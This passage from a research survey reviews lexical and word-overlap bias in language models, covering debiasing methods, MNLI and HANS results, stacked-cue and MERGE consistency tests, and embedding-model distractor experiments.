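for all answers yᵢ and yⱼ, where N counts the examples with a given answer and feature value b. If "not" occurs mostly in negative reviews, for instance, the model adds negations to positive ones, turning "remembering" into "cannot forget". This is close to Gardner and colleagues' condition for an unbiased dataset, except that it applies only to the features the search finds.

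Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, changed the loss. Each training example appears in three forms: by itself, after an instruction that describes the right way to do the task, and after one that recommends a misleading rule. With losses L₀, L₊ and L₋ for the three forms, training minimises

L = L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋)

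The minus sign rewards the model for making the correct answer less likely when the instruction is to use the misleading rule. With γ at 0.1, this term has a small weight. At test time the model receives neither instruction. Like the bias-only models, the method needs someone to describe the shortcut, but a sentence or two of ordinary English is enough.

The table shows percent accuracy before and after each intervention. For the prompted models, it gives the method with the highest HANS score, which slightly overstates the results.

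| Model | Set-up | Intervention | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompted | Best of four methods | 75.9 → 78.4 | 69.9 → 70.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Prompted | Best of four methods | 84.4 → 84.2 | 76.5 → 77.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | Prompted | Best of four methods | 88.6 → 88.7 | 79.8 → 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuned on several tasks | Rewritten data | 84.3 → 83.8 | 69.4 → 72.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Fine-tuned on several tasks | Rewritten data | 76.2 → 75.7 | 65.5 → 67.0 |
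| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuned on part of MNLI | Contrasting instructions | 92.0 → 91.5 | 69.6 → 73.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fine-tuned on part of MNLI | Contrasting instructions | 92.8 → 92.9 | 72.2 → 74.7 |

The three results for Llama 3.1 8B show MNLI accuracies of 76%, 84% and 92%, but HANS scores all close to 70%. Fine-tuning made the model much better at ordinary examples without making it more robust. RoBERTa-Base, a far smaller model, reached 74.5% on HANS. The training sets and prompts differ too much for a precise comparison, but size alone doesn't remove overlap bias.

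The interventions gained between 1 and 3.5 points, about as much as on RoBERTa, with almost no loss of MNLI accuracy. The gains from contrasting instructions came from non-entailments, where accuracy rose from 39.2% to 47.5% for Llama and from 45.1% to 50.3% for Qwen, while accuracy on entailments stayed near 99%. Simply adding the correct instruction to the training examples helped Llama a little and Qwen not at all. After debiasing, both models still got about half of the non-entailments wrong.

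These experiments cover changes to the data, the loss and the way a prompted model gives its answer. None tested a constraint like HEX or measured bias towards predicting contradiction when a hypothesis contains a negation word.

### Several cues in the same example

Newer models still tend to answer as the old shortcuts would predict. Sun, Kan and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on 3,000 MNLI pairs whose sentences were very similar in meaning according to BERTScore, a measure that compares the vectors of their words. The three labels were equally common, but GPT-5.1 answered "entailment" for 40.7% of the pairs and "neutral" for only 24.0%. For 3,000 very dissimilar pairs, the figures were 24.7% and 44.0%. Some of these answers may be reasonable disagreements with the crowdworkers. Sun, Kan and colleagues also list high and low word overlap, but not negation, among the cues that affect GPT-5.1.

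They then built a test in which every example has five cues that all suggest entailment, including high overlap, a short hypothesis and a word such as "might". Even models that could reason before answering scored low, with GPT-5.1 at 57.1%, Gemini 3 Flash at 56.2% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 63.4%. On a version with three cues per example, the same models scored between 82% and 88%.

The steep drop is weaker evidence of lexical bias than it seems, because of how the test creates its neutral examples. In one entailment example, the premise is that Morgan is a plumber and he builds furniture, and the hypothesis is that he might build furniture. The neutral examples follow the same pattern but omit "he" from the premise. The intended label is "neutral" because Morgan could be a woman, but many readers would take "he" in the hypothesis to mean Morgan and answer "entailment". A model that read the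 pronoun this way and made no other mistakes would score 67%.

*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that large language models also tend to be less accurate on NLI pairs with longer sentences and less shared wording. Rajaee and colleagues similarly found that BERT misses entailments when overlap is low. The 2025 study used Levenshtein distance to measure overlap, which is the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other. This distance is usually larger for longer sentences, so the trends for length and overlap are hard to separate.

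### Consistency when overlap stays the same

All of these tests make the shortcut misleading, whereas *MERGE* (Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, 2025) keeps the shortcuts intact. It replaces a word that occurs in both sentences of an SNLI or MNLI pair, such as "girl", with another word that suits the context, using the same replacement in both places. Overlap, grammar and label stay the same, so a model that labels the original pair correctly from its meaning should also label the variants correctly. The replacements came from masked language models such as BERT, and manual checks rated between 91% and 100% of the sampled variants as good.

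Each original pair has at least 20 variants, and a model gets credit for the pair only if it labels a minimum share of the variants correctly. Zgreabăn and colleagues raised this share until the model's score fell to its accuracy on the original pairs. For most models, including Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, this happened at a share of about 50%. The highest share was 58%, for a BERT-Large model. Zgreabăn and colleagues conclude that the models generalise poorly.

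That conclusion is too strong, because even a very consistent model can have a low value on this measure. For example, a model could get every variant right for 88 of 100 pairs, every variant wrong for eight, and 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the variants right for the other four. It treats all the variants alike for 96 pairs, but if its accuracy on the original pairs is 90%, its score on the variants drops below that once the required share exceeds 60%.

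When models labelled the original pair correctly, they also labelled 97% of the variants correctly. Replacing verbs caused more errors than replacing nouns or adjectives. Models are therefore somewhat inconsistent even without a misleading cue, and part of their error rate on tests such as HANS may have the same source.

### Lexical bias in embedding models

Large language models are also used as embedding models, which turn each text into a single vector so that texts can be compared by distance. These models resemble Zhou and Bansal's classifier, which also encoded the two sentences separately, but the comparison uses a fixed distance measure instead of a trained prediction layer.

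Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested such vectors at every layer of several models. They used Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each with and without instruction tuning, and two embedding models, one based on Qwen3 and one on Gemma 3.

Each test item has three sentences:

- **Anchor (a):** "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake."
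- **Paraphrase (p):** "The child looks at a cupcake while holding a spoon."
- **Distractor (d):** "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake."

The model succeeds if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor:

dist(a, p) < min{dist(a, d), dist(p, d)}

Here the anchor and the distractor contain exactly the same words, so a model that only averaged word embeddings would give them the same vector and always fail.

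All the models failed at every depth, though less often in the later layers. Instruction tuning helped only in the second half of the network. The specialised embedding models were almost perfect on a test where the distractor names a different person or place, but did much worse when only a colour, a size or the relation between two objects changed. The vectors may still encode these differences, and a trained prediction layer might detect them even when the distance between vectors doesn't reflect them.

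The middle layers had the most failures, and at about the same depth a linear probe had the most trouble recovering individual words from the model's vectors. Shared wording can therefore dominate the distances between representations even when the words themselves are hard to recover, which is another reason not to treat low extractability as proof that a bias is gone.

Rizwan and colleagues also compared real summaries of news articles with distractors that reused the wording without summarising the article. BERTScore rated the distractor at least as highly as the real summary in 64% of cases. BARTScore, which uses the probability that a language model would generate the text, did so in 20%.

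The other use was model editing, which changes a single fact in a language model. After an edit, the most likely answer changed for 56.6% of unrelated questions with similar wording and for 49.3% of those with different wording. Shared words made these side effects more common, but most of the effect remained without them.
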